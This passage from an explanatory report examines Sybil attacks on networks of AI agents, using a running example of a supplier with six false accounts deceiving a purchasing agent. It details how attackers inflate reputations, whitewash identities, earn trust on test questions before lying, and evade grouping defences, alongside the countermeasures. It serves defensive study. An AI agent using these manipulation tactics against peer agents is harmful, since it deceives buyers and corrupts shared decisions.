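CopyCatch and SynchroTrap need a record of repeated joint actions, but the supplier can win an order with six answers to one question. Harm also comes quickly, since most models in the group chats reached half their final level of false answers within one round, whereas SynchroTrap compares about a week of activity and then takes up to 15 hours to combine the results. Facebook could remove false likes from a Page's count afterwards, but a purchasing agent that has already paid the supplier can't undo its decision so easily.

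A detector that acts after a few messages will make more mistakes than one that waits for more, and even a low error rate causes many false alarms when false identities are rare. Suppose 1 percent of the 10,000 agents on a network are false, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest agents. It will flag 95 false agents and 198 honest ones.

| | Agents | Flagged |
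|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags, about a third, are right. For 90 percent of flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of honest agents. SynchroTrap got 99 percent of its flags right partly by ignoring small groups, a rule that would have missed the supplier's six accounts.

The network could run a second detector on the 293 flagged agents. If that detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 false agents and only four honest ones. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both detectors could flag an honest firm's twenty agents for sharing a model and a schedule.

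### Exclusion or a lower weight

If the network excluded everyone the first detector flagged, it would lose 198 honest agents to remove 95 false ones. An attacker might also get an honest agent excluded by copying its timing and wording until the detector flagged them both.

A lower weight does less harm to honest agents, but a fixed discount fails when an attacker can easily create more identities. Suppose the purchasing agent's software flags the supplier's six accounts and counts each as a quarter of a vote. Their combined 1.5 votes against four noes give odds of 32 to 1 against the supplier. With 20 accounts, the supplier would have five votes, and the odds would be 4 to 1 in its favour. Similarly, when Fung and colleagues removed the step that pushes FoolsGold's low weights down to 0, the 990 Sybil clients overwhelmed the honest ones.

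Counting each flagged group as a single vote avoids this, because extra accounts add no votes and a group flagged by mistake still gets one. As with SumUp, this protects a vote count but not a language model that reads the messages.

Facebook also used milder penalties. It made flagged accounts pass a test, such as a CAPTCHA, and cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group. This limited the harm to real owners of hijacked accounts but let some attackers continue. SynchroTrap detected between 5 and 15 percent of the accounts a second time, some of them after an attacker or the real owner had passed the test.

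### Where rate signals still help

Timing is most useful against attackers who need many identities or use the same ones repeatedly. If a network allowed ten registrations an hour from each internet address, an attacker with one address would need more than 11 years to register a million agents. On Moltbook, this could have taken minutes. Attackers can use more addresses, and the accounts SynchroTrap caught had used about 1.2 million, or roughly 1,000 per campaign. Even with 1,000 addresses, a million registrations would take about four days, which gives the network time to notice. The supplier, however, could register its six accounts immediately.

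Detection can also make it harder for attackers to recover the cost of false identities by reusing them. The network needed a fee of more than $8,333 per account to deter a supplier that reuses its six accounts on ten buyers. If a detector removed the accounts after five orders, a fee above $4,167 would be enough. That fee is still too high for many honest participants, but faster detection would lower it further.

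Someone has to see all five orders to detect the pattern. Facebook had a record of every like on its site, but an open network may have no operator with a similar record, and each purchasing agent sees only the answers to its own questions. Buyers could pool what they know, but doing so would reveal which suppliers they were considering, and an attacker could add false records under more identities.

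## What can reputation do when one attacker holds several identities?

Buyers who pooled their records could also give each peer a reputation score, a number that sums up how it has behaved. An agent could then listen more to peers with high scores. This works best if each party has one identity and keeps it. An attacker with several identities can abandon any whose scores fall, build up good records to make one profitable lie believable, or have the identities praise one another.

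### From past answers to a score

*Deliberative Curation*, the proposal for a knowledge base whose entries agents vote on, uses a simple and common kind of score. The software counts an agent's good outcomes, *g*, and its bad outcomes, *b*, and calculates

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A new agent has a score of 0.5, and an agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones has a score of 0.75. The added 1 and 2 stop a single lucky answer from producing a perfect score. An agent that has been inactive for a long time keeps its score, but new outcomes change it more easily because old outcomes gradually count for less. The score affects how much the agent's vote counts and whether it may review other agents' work.

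Suppose the purchasing agent's network scores its peers this way, and one of the supplier's accounts has two good outcomes and eight bad ones, for a score of 0.25. If the supplier's five other accounts each report ten good dealings with that account, its score rises to 0.85. A network can look for accounts that support one another unusually often, but competent honest agents also support one another this often.

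The supplier could instead drop the account and register a new one, which doubles its score to 0.5. This is called whitewashing.

The supplier could also have all six accounts answer 18 easy questions truthfully, which gives each a score of 0.95, and then have them all lie about its deliveries. Even if the buyer reports the lie, each account still scores 0.90. With more accounts, the supplier could use a fresh set for each lie while the others kept earning good ratings.

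### Why honest newcomers pay for free names

Names that are free to create cause problems for reputation systems even when nobody can fake praise. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a game in which everyone can see a truthful record of what each name has done. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of new players replace them.

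If players have to keep their names, they can all cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A player then loses more by cheating than they gain. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer, and the others will cooperate again. To prevent this, the players have to treat newcomers worse than veterans. Friedman and Resnick describe how newcomers can "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans who sometimes cheat them. A veteran who cheated another veteran and changed names would have to pay dues again and so lose what they gained.

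Honest newcomers also suffer, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of their meetings, and the average payoff is about 5 percent lower than under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If players instead treated newcomers well until anyone cheated, and then all cheated forever, a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

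Outside the game, dues can be milder. An eBay seller might ship at once to an established buyer but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. The purchasing agent could give a new peer's answers almost no weight until the peer has a record. The supplier's six new accounts would then have little effect, but so would an honest new peer.

Dues are also less effective against an attacker who holds several names at once. In the game, each player uses one name at a time, but the supplier could pay dues on six accounts and then have six veteran accounts.

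### Names that are free but irreplaceable

Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one free name that they can't replace. An intermediary issues at most one such name per person in each "arena", which might be a single forum or a group of related ones. Other players distrust anyone who uses an ordinary name, so honest players choose the irreplaceable one. Newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, because a cheat can't return as a trusted newcomer.

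The intermediary doesn't have to know who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope. A person writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, makes sure this person hasn't asked before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The person then takes out the letter and shows it to others as proof that the name is valid.

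A cryptographic method called a blind signature does the same with numbers. The person multiplies a new public key by a random number before sending it for signing and removes the random factor afterwards. The intermediary could still guess who owns a name from when it first appears, so people should wait a random time before using theirs.

Such names would stop one person from whitewashing and from holding several trusted identities at once. But as with any one-per-person credential, the issuer has to recognise repeat applicants, and people could lend their names to an attacker. Anyone who loses their key or gets an undeserved bad record also can't start again with a new name.

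### Copying the network

Mutual praise remains a problem for any symmetric reputation formula. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no such formula can be sybilproof. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains that a formula is symmetric if renaming the agents doesn't change the scores, so the scores depend only on the pattern of who recommended whom. Averages and simple counts of recommendations are symmetric.

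The proof works by copying the network. Suppose A and B both recommend C, C recommends A, and nobody recommends B. A typical rule would rank C first and B last. B now registers three new identities, A′, B′ and C′, and has them recommend one another in the same pattern.

| Original recommendations | Copied recommendations |
|---|---|
| A recommends C | A′ recommends C′ |
| B recommends C | B′ recommends C′ |
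| C recommends A | C′ recommends A′ |

Swapping the names of the originals and the copies would leave the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give C′ the same score as C. B was in last place and now owns an identity that ties for first, without having deceived any honest agent. The attack works on a network of any size where anyone can see the recommendations. A rule that gives everyone the same score would resist it but would be useless.

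The purchasing agent can tell C from C′ if it starts from its own experience. If it has dealt with A, A's recommendation leads it to C, but nothing leads it to C′. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules that follow paths or flows from one party's viewpoint are sybilproof. SumUp and Anduin calculate maximum flow, which is a rule of this general kind. The drawback is that these rules don't produce a single public score. Two honest agents may rate the same peer differently, and an agent with no experience can't rate anyone.

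Cheng and Friedman considered a fixed network. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues studied networks whose members do work for one another, as in file sharing, and proposed stricter requirements for reputation rules.

### EigenTrust and its seeds

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, shows how much the starting point matters. Each agent divides its trust among the peers it has had good dealings with. The scores then spread through the network in rounds:

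next t = (1 − ε) Cᵀ t + ε p

Here *t* is the list of all scores, which add up to 1, and *C* records how each agent divides its trust. The term Cᵀt is what each agent would receive if everyone passed on their whole score. A small share of the total, ε, goes instead to the agents listed in *p*, usually a few seeds that an administrator has vetted. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing.

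Suppose a network has four honest agents and the supplier's six accounts. Each honest agent gives 5 percent of its trust to the supplier's accounts, perhaps because they gave a few good answers, and the rest to other honest agents. The supplier's accounts form a ring and pass trust only to one another. The table shows the supplier's share of the total score once the scores settle, with six accounts and with 96.

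| Who receives the share ε | 6 accounts | 96 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ε = 0) | 100% | 100% |
| All identities equally (ε = 0.2) | 67% | 97% |
| Honest seeds only (ε = 0.2) | 17% | 17% |

Without the share ε, a little trust flows into the ring in every round and none flows out, so the supplier ends up with all of it. If every identity receives part of ε, the supplier gains by adding accounts, but if only honest seeds receive it, 90 extra accounts add nothing, because the ring can hold only trust that honest agents pass to it. The defense therefore depends on choosing honest seeds. If one of four seeds belonged to the supplier, the supplier's share would rise from 17 to 37.5 percent.

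*Deliberative Curation* treats EigenTrust with seeds as sybilproof, while Prost lists it as limited by its trusted peers but not sybilproof. The example supports Prost, because the supplier gains from adding a second account. A single account can't recommend itself, so it would pass all its trust back to the honest agents and hold 3.8 percent of the total score. If the supplier added a second account and had the two recommend only each other, the first would hold 9.3 percent and the pair 17 percent. Further accounts wouldn't raise the supplier's combined share.

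### A small weight for every newcomer

*Deliberative Curation* combines an agent's own record with its EigenTrust score and keeps the resulting weight between a minimum and a maximum. New identities get the minimum, *w*, so *m* of them can add at most about *m* × *w* to a vote. This limit still grows with the number of identities. If a newcomer has a weight of 0.05 and an established agent has a weight of 1, 80 new accounts carry as much weight as four established agents. The paper acknowledges this and also recommends limits on registration.

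Reputation improved decisions in the paper's simulations, which used 100 simple programs rather than language models. Some of the programs were lazy, broken or malicious. When 40 percent were honest, 82.6 percent of the accepted entries were good, compared with 79.4 percent when the system ignored reputation. When 25 percent were honest, the figures were 80.7 and 73.8 percent. Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped more. Without it, some programs copied whichever voter had the highest reputation, and the share of good entries fell to 74.4 percent when 40 percent of programs were honest and 72.1 percent when 25 percent were.

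The simulation did not test a Sybil attack, since the attackers could not add identities. The way the system updates reputation would make such an attack worse, because an agent gains reputation when its vote agrees with the weighted majority, whether or not the majority is right. An attacker who controlled the majority would therefore gain reputation from each false entry it approved, and honest agents who objected would lose reputation. The system can later penalise everyone who approved a false entry, but only if a dispute succeeds.

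### Influence that an identity has to earn

Other methods give an identity influence only after its advice has proved useful. In *The Influence Limiter* (2007), Resnick and Sami designed such a method for recommender systems. Each rater has a reputation, and its advice moves the system's prediction by a fraction β, which equals the rater's reputation up to a maximum of 1:

new prediction = (1 − β) × old prediction + β × suggested prediction

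When the true answer is known, the rater's reputation changes by

β × (error of old prediction − error of suggested prediction)

where the error is the square of the distance from the truth.

Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the supplier will deliver on time. A new account with a reputation of 0.01 says it will. If the account were reliable, its report would justify a prediction of 80 percent, but with such a low reputation it moves the agent's prediction only to 50.3 percent. The account's reputation then falls to about 0.006 if the delivery is late, or rises to about 0.012 if it is on time. If the agent's prediction started at 50 percent each time, the account would need 25 correct answers to gain full influence.

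This deals with all three ways of cheating. A second account that repeats the first gets no credit, because it doesn't improve the prediction further. An account that starts again loses whatever influence it had earned. An account gains reputation only by improving predictions by at least that amount, so the harm it does can exceed the help it has given by at most its starting reputation. Replacing a 50% prediction with a certain and wrong one adds 0.75 to the error, so the supplier would need at least 75 new accounts to do that much net harm.

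A network where identities are free to create needs a much lower starting reputation. With 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the supplier would need at least 7,500 accounts, while an honest newcomer would need 49 correct answers instead of 25. As the starting reputation falls, the number of correct answers a newcomer needs rises slowly compared with the number of accounts an attacker needs.

The method counts errors on all questions equally, so an account could gain influence on $10 orders and then use it on a $5,000 order. The network could fix this by multiplying each error by the value of the order.

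DSybil, which Yu, Shi and colleagues presented in 2009, protects people who choose among items such as files or news stories. Each user's software keeps its own trust scores. A voter has no trust until it has voted for an item that the user tried and liked, and it loses trust when the user tries an item it voted for and finds it bad. Voting for an item that trusted voters already support strongly earns no trust, so Sybil identities can't build good records on obvious choices. The method relies on a few active honest voters who together vote for many of the good items. In the researchers' evaluation, recommendations stayed good even when an attacker controlled a million computers.

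*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a system that limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, even when people can barely tell whether someone has done them a favour. The worst-case loss to each honest user doesn't depend on the number of users, and groups with incompatible tastes can use the system together. But because the limit applies to each malicious user separately, the total damage can still grow if one attacker creates many identities.

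### Questions whose answers nobody checks

The influence limiter needs the true answer to each question, and DSybil needs the user to try an item and judge it. An agent that places an order will soon find out whether it arrives on time. But many questions that agents ask one another, such as whether a historical claim is true or which of two strategies would have worked better, are never tested this way. Without a test, every account keeps its starting reputation, however often it lies. If the network instead treats the majority's answer as the true one, an attacker can use false identities to form the majority.

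Feedback can also be one-sided. If the purchasing agent's peers warn it against a supplier and it buys elsewhere, it never learns whether the warning was true. A competitor could use false identities to discredit the supplier at little risk, because a warning that works prevents the purchase that would show it was false. The agent could test some warnings by placing small orders with suppliers it has been told to avoid, but it would have to accept some late deliveries.

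Prost found a similar problem in simulations of a reputation system for scientific publishing, where members stake their reputation on criticisms of one another's papers. The system could rarely settle these criticisms because it seldom had the evidence it needed. Prost also scored members by their weakest signal instead of their average, so that inflating one signal gained them little. Networks of fake identities then lost rank if they manipulated the signals more than slightly, but the system also ranked honest members less accurately.

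### Ratings that cost a fraction of a cent

A reputation score can mean little without such safeguards, as the open agent registries of ERC-8004 show. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains, and its registries have been in use since January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May, when the registries held about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

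Xiong and colleagues found that the median cost of posting one rating on the Base blockchain was $0.0027, and that one top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average score above 90 out of 100. The same attack cost $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of the attack. Ramji and colleagues, who designed Anduin, cite the $0.0027 figure slightly differently, as the cost of manipulating a median reputation.

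An agent with more ratings is a little harder to promote. If it has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, raising the average to a target *T* takes

n × (T − m) / (100 − T)

ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more to reach 90, at a total cost of 2.7 cents on Base. In fact, one would do, because the registry doesn't limit ratings to 100. A single rating of 190 would also bring the average to 90. False ratings can ruin an agent too. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced this to zero.

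Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the range of ratings and using a median or trimmed average. This is worth doing because it would stop one extreme rating from deciding the score, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with many identities. The average rated agent on Base had only about four ratings, so an attacker could outnumber them with five false ones for 1.4 cents. They also recommend capping the combined influence of reviewers who share a source of funds, and requiring evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On each blockchain, between 98.7 and 100 percent of the ratings included no proof of payment or link to a task.

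The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account. To look for this, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer. By this test, 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base belonged to groups with a shared funder. Without these reviewers' ratings, 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 percent of rated agents, respectively, would have had no valid ratings left.

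A shared funder doesn't prove a Sybil attack, since unrelated people might receive their first money from the same exchange. But many of the largest groups gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other reviewers, the suspicious ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study didn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores.

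The standard's designers warn that the raw average is open to Sybil attacks and never meant it as a measure of trust. They expect other services to choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer ratings needed for this did not yet exist. *AgentValve* (2026) points out a further danger for agents that use such a score to authorise payments. The score doesn't limit how much an agent pays, so a rating that costs less than a cent could allow a very large payment.

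### Good at one task, trusted with another

An agent that is good at one task may be bad at another, so a network might keep a separate score for each skill. Many agents have little or no record in a given skill, but the network can estimate those scores from their results in related skills. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. They used the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps whose outcomes a program can check.

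Agents that did well with a note-taking app also tended to do well with a phone app, so it was reasonable to use one record to help predict the other. Xia and Wang gave each note-taking result a tenth of the weight of a phone result:

phone score = (phone successes + 0.1 × note successes) / (phone attempts + 0.1 × note attempts)

Suppose an attacker has completed one note-taking task and never attempted a phone task. Its phone score is 0.1/0.1, or 1, because the low weight cancels out. The network therefore ranks this agent above an honest one that has succeeded in most of its many phone tasks. In the experiment, the gap in true ability between the best agent and the chosen one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

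Limiting how much evidence an agent can accumulate doesn't help, because one success is enough. Splitting 24 successes among as many as six identities worked as well for the attacker as giving them all to one. A whitewasher, an attacker who sheds a bad reputation by taking a new name, also got past the defense after a few easy successes.

The attack stopped working when Xia and Wang ignored an agent's record on related skills until it had attempted the skill itself. The attacker can get around this rule by deliberately failing one phone task, but that failure counts in full, while each note-taking success counts for a tenth. The attacker then needed 64 note-taking successes to win the phone tasks, and 64 were not enough after two or more failures.

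This defence makes the attack harder but relies on a program that checks every result. In the supplier example, an account might earn a perfect record by converting currencies and then give advice about deliveries. The network should ignore that record until buyers have checked the account's answers to some questions about deliveries.

### The same name with a different agent behind it

A reputation score is useful only if the agent that earned it resembles the one that answers now. People change slowly, but an agent's owner can replace its model or rewrite its instructions in seconds without changing its name. The owner may do this to attack or to save money with a cheaper model. The model's provider may also update it without the owner doing anything.

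An identity can also change owners. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and an owner can replace the file that describes what an agent does. The registry attaches ratings to the identity's number, so they stay when the owner or the file changes. Transfers are often innocent. For example, one platform on Base registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other accounts. But the supplier could buy six identities with excellent records instead of spending months earning them. A market in names does have one advantage, because the chance to sell a good name gives its owner a reason to keep behaving well until the end, according to research by Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick cite.

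Punishment also works differently on agents than on people. *Deliberative Curation* notes that an agent without memory may have no record of losing reputation, so the loss can't teach it to behave better. Its owner can fix it, but an owner with several identities might find it easier to switch to another.

A network could ask for a credential that identifies the agent's code, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, and reset the score whenever the code changes. But an honest owner who updated an agent every month would face a newcomer's disadvantages every month, and might put off useful updates to protect the score. The network could instead keep part of the old score, but the right amount depends on how similarly the old and new versions behave, which nobody can know until someone has checked some of the new version's answers.

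## How should an agent weigh agreement when some peers may be false?

No barrier keeps out every false identity, and someone may have hijacked an agent after it earned a good reputation. The purchasing agent should therefore expect some of the ten answers it reads to be false. It can still judge the answers itself, count related peers as one, or check the claim without relying on its peers. Researchers have tested several such methods, but rarely against an attacker who coordinated several identities.

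### Scoring each answer

Anand and Pappas restored agreement with a filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals. This works for numbers, but written arguments have no highest or lowest. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted the idea to text in a protocol called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent first answers the question alone and scores its own answer between 0 and 1 for correctness. It then repeats four steps:

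1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives, ignoring any confidence the sender claims.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to *F* of the lowest.
4. It writes a new answer using the remaining ones and their scores.

*F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent may have, counting honest agents that make mistakes. If *F* = 2 and an agent answers 0.7 while its neighbours answer 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the agent discards the 0.4 and the 0.2 and keeps the 0.6.

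The network also needs enough connections to survive this filtering. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. Lee and colleagues require *r* = *F* + 1, so that the network stays connected even after every agent ignores *F* neighbours. When all *n* agents can talk to one another, *r* is half of *n*, rounded up. Seven agents can therefore tolerate three unreliable ones among them, while the 3f + 1 bound allows only two. The protocol can tolerate more because it doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree.

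The purchasing agent and its ten peers make eleven agents, so *r* is 6 and *F* can be at most 5. The supplier has six accounts, one more than this limit.

Lee and colleagues tested groups of seven agents over six rounds. In one experiment, four agents ran a stronger model, two ran a weaker one, and one was an attacker. On 500 mathematics problems, the weaker agents' accuracy rose from about 43 percent to 55 to 60 percent, and the stronger agents' accuracy rose from 68 percent to 71 or 72 percent. Under an earlier method that trusts each sender's stated confidence, the stronger agents' accuracy fell to between 47 and 55 percent.

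A harder test had three attackers and four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The honest agents solved every problem from a mathematics competition on their own. After consulting their peers, they solved 93 percent with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10 percent with the earlier method. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage, but the agents did better without consulting their peers.

The attackers in these tests only replayed a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence in them, which Self-Anchored Consensus ignores by design. They did not tailor arguments to their listeners. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that an insider trained to persuade remained effective against existing defences, but that training honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed its effect.

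Scoring also works poorly on questions that an agent can't check by reasoning, such as whether a supplier delivers on time. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt a wrong answer more often when they already find it plausible, and such an answer would presumably also get a high score. An agent's confidence in its own work is also a doubtful standard. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence during long tasks did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

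### How one persistent agent can dominate

An attacker can win an argument just by never changing its position. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people in groups form opinions. In each round, an agent's belief becomes

new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × average of peers' beliefs]

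The number γ is the agent's stubbornness, meaning how attached it is to its starting belief. The agent's agreeableness is 1 − α, the weight it gives to its peers rather than its own current belief. Each peer's weight in the average represents that peer's influence, and these weights add up to 1.

Suppose five honest agents start out certain that a claim is false, and one attacker always insists that it is true. Each honest agent has γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5 and gives its five peers equal influence. The honest agents settle on a 47 percent probability that the claim is true. The attacker accounts for only a fifth of the peer influence on each honest agent, but it also influences that agent indirectly by changing the beliefs of the other four. If the attacker had five identities instead of one, the honest agents would settle on 71 percent.

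If the honest agents had no stubbornness (γ = 0), even one attacker would eventually convince them completely, because they would keep moving towards the group's average while the attacker never moved.

This formula describes the behaviour of language model agents fairly well, although they don't calculate it. Abedini and colleagues had agents report probabilities over ten rounds of discussion, then fitted the formula to the reports. It explained 85 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers left the last three rounds out of the fit, the formula still explained 77 to 97 percent of the variation in those rounds.

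An attack's success rate was the share of initially correct answers that honest agents abandoned, counting only questions that the whole group got right without an attacker. The average was 33 percent when all agents could talk to one another, 65 percent when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, where every message had to pass through it, and 24 percent when the attacker was at the edge of the star.

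By the formula, adding honest agents, making them more stubborn, or giving the attacker less influence should each weaken the attack. But stubbornness makes it harder for honest agents to agree, and a stubborn agent that is honestly mistaken can mislead the others. Reducing the attacker's influence avoids these problems if the system can identify the agents that deserve less. In the example with one attacker, cutting its weight from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the honest agents' final belief from 47 to 18 percent.

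### Trust weights that respond to mistakes

Abedini and colleagues tried to reduce the attacker's influence by testing every agent. The system's owner asks each agent ten warm-up questions with known answers. The agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80 percent accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. Software places this weight beside the agent's name in each message, and agents are instructed to follow trusted peers rather than the majority.

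An attacker can defeat this defense by answering the warm-up questions correctly. The owner can respond by checking a random fifth of later questions and raising or lowering each agent's weight according to the answer it gave before discussion. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent.

| Model | No trust weights | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker earns trust first | Warm-up and random checks, attacker earns trust first |
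|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

Trust weights worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. When the attacker earned trust first, weights based on the warm-up alone did much worse than no defence, because the software then instructed honest agents to believe the attacker. Adding random checks undid most of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than they did without trust weights.

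This attacker lied on every question after the warm-up. An attacker that lied only on one valuable order would have a four in five chance of avoiding a check on it. The defence also needs an owner who can set questions with known answers, and an open network may not have one. These trust tests used only one attacker, but each identity earns its own weight, so six accounts that passed the warm-up would presumably gain six times the influence of one.

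### Counting groups instead of voices

An aggregator can also give less weight to peers that seem to belong together. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) develops such a rule for truth discovery, the problem of working out which answers are right and which sources are reliable without knowing any correct answers. Classical methods treat agreement as a sign of reliability, which can fail badly when many agents run on the same weak model.

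Berti-Equille tested 13 agents built on five base models on 160 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Six of them ran on Llama 3.2, and each of those six was right less than half the time. A majority vote was right on 62.4 percent of questions. Dawid-Skene, a standard method, was right on only 50 percent because it estimated that the six agreeing agents were the most reliable.

The new rule splits one vote equally among the members of each group, so each of the six Llama agents gets a sixth of a vote. It then estimates each agent's reliability and repeats the count. Accuracy rose to 71.6 percent on the 160 questions. On 10,000 questions, accuracy was 67.4 percent with a majority vote and 70.7 percent with the new rule.

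The groups can come from a record of each agent's base model or from the answers themselves. With the second method, an agent's weight is

1 / (1 + number of other agents that usually give the same answers)

Berti-Equille also added false agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each school science question. When the false agents shared a base model and the rule was given that information, accuracy stayed at about 86 percent however many there were. When they appeared to run on different models, grouping agents by their answers kept accuracy at about 72 percent. Another version grouped agents that seemed to make the same mistakes, and its accuracy fell to about 46 percent. Once the false agents were a majority, that version treated their answers as correct and so found no shared mistakes.

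This is a direct test against coordinated identities, but the false agents were easy to detect because they agreed on every question. The supplier could have its six accounts answer most questions at random and agree only about its deliveries. Suppose the software groups agents that agree on at least 60 percent of yes-or-no questions and gives each group one vote. Honest peers that are each independently right 80 percent of the time agree with one another on 68 percent, so the four honest peers would share one vote. The supplier's accounts would agree with one another on about 50 percent, so they would keep six votes. Later rounds might lower the weight of accounts that answer at random, but the supplier would start with six votes to the honest peers' one.

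An agent that groups its peers by base model is also easy to fool if the peers report their own models. Even if the reports are accurate, the supplier can run each account on a different model.

Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that a tiny change in similarity can give an account a whole extra vote. Clone-robust rules are meant to avoid this by making similar reports share weight, with the share changing gradually as the distance between reports grows. A hundred copies of one report then have little effect on the weight of the others. But the result depends on how the rule measures distance. If it compares wording, the supplier can defeat it by rewording its reports, as Bara did with a text filter.

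Discounting groups can also discard good answers. In smaller groups that Berti-Equille formed from the 13 agents, discounting usually helped when the largest block was weaker than the rest, but usually reduced accuracy on MMLU when that block was the most accurate. In another test, adding ten slightly altered copies of the strongest agent raised the majority vote to 81 percent, while the new rule stayed at 71 or 72 percent. Berti-Equille found no way to distinguish these cases without some known answers. With 20 known answers, picking the best single agent worked better, and that agent was right about 80 percent of the time.

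### Telling a model to count each source once

If the agent reads the messages itself, its owner might instruct it not to count repeated evidence twice. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 problems, each with three reports from each of two sources. The correlation between reports from the same source ranged from 0 to 1. Their instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source, and they measured the squared distance between each model's answer and the correct probability.

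The instruction never helped Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which already weighed the reports almost perfectly. Both models followed it in every problem. When reports from one source were independent, following it raised their squared error by 0.044, about a third as large as the unavoidable error due to chance.

The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give too much weight to reports from the same source. The instruction increased its error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were exact copies. The instruction began to help at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

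GPT-6 Luna usually ignored the reports and repeated its starting probability. It almost never followed the instruction properly, but the instruction still reduced its error by 0.014 when the reports were independent. An owner therefore can't judge the instruction by whether the model obeys it, and has to compare the model's answers with and without the instruction on questions with known answers.

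A milder note explained that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm, but it reduced Haiku's error on exact copies by only 0.003. Another option would be to take the majority within each source. Shao and colleagues calculated that, when reports are independent, this has less than half the error of using the earliest report. It also prevents an attacker from controlling a source's vote just by reporting first.

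*Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models count restated evidence when the prompt includes statements about sources. Shao and colleagues report that such statements can also weaken the effect of documents that are not copies, by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. The change is small, equivalent to dividing the odds by 1.04 to 1.13, but it is in the wrong direction.

Labels alone may not be enough either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models separate tasks of recognising reports of the same medical trial and combining their evidence. The models could recognise the connection but still gave such reports too much credit. Allowing a model to answer "unsure" doesn't solve the problem. When Metales and colleagues offered this option for invented claims, Microsoft's phi4 accepted about a third of the claims after one report and 96 percent after three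 identical copies.

None of these instructions would help much against an attacker who falsifies the source labels. Shao and colleagues gave models correct labels and included no attackers.

### Removing a message to see who depends on it

In a discussion, an agent's vote may only repeat what one persuasive peer said. An aggregator could test for this by rerunning each honest agent's decision with one peer's message removed. If the vote changes, it depended on that message, and the aggregator could discount the vote. For example, if an attacker persuades three of five honest agents to vote yes, and all three vote no without the attacker's message, their yes votes add no evidence beyond the attacker's own vote.

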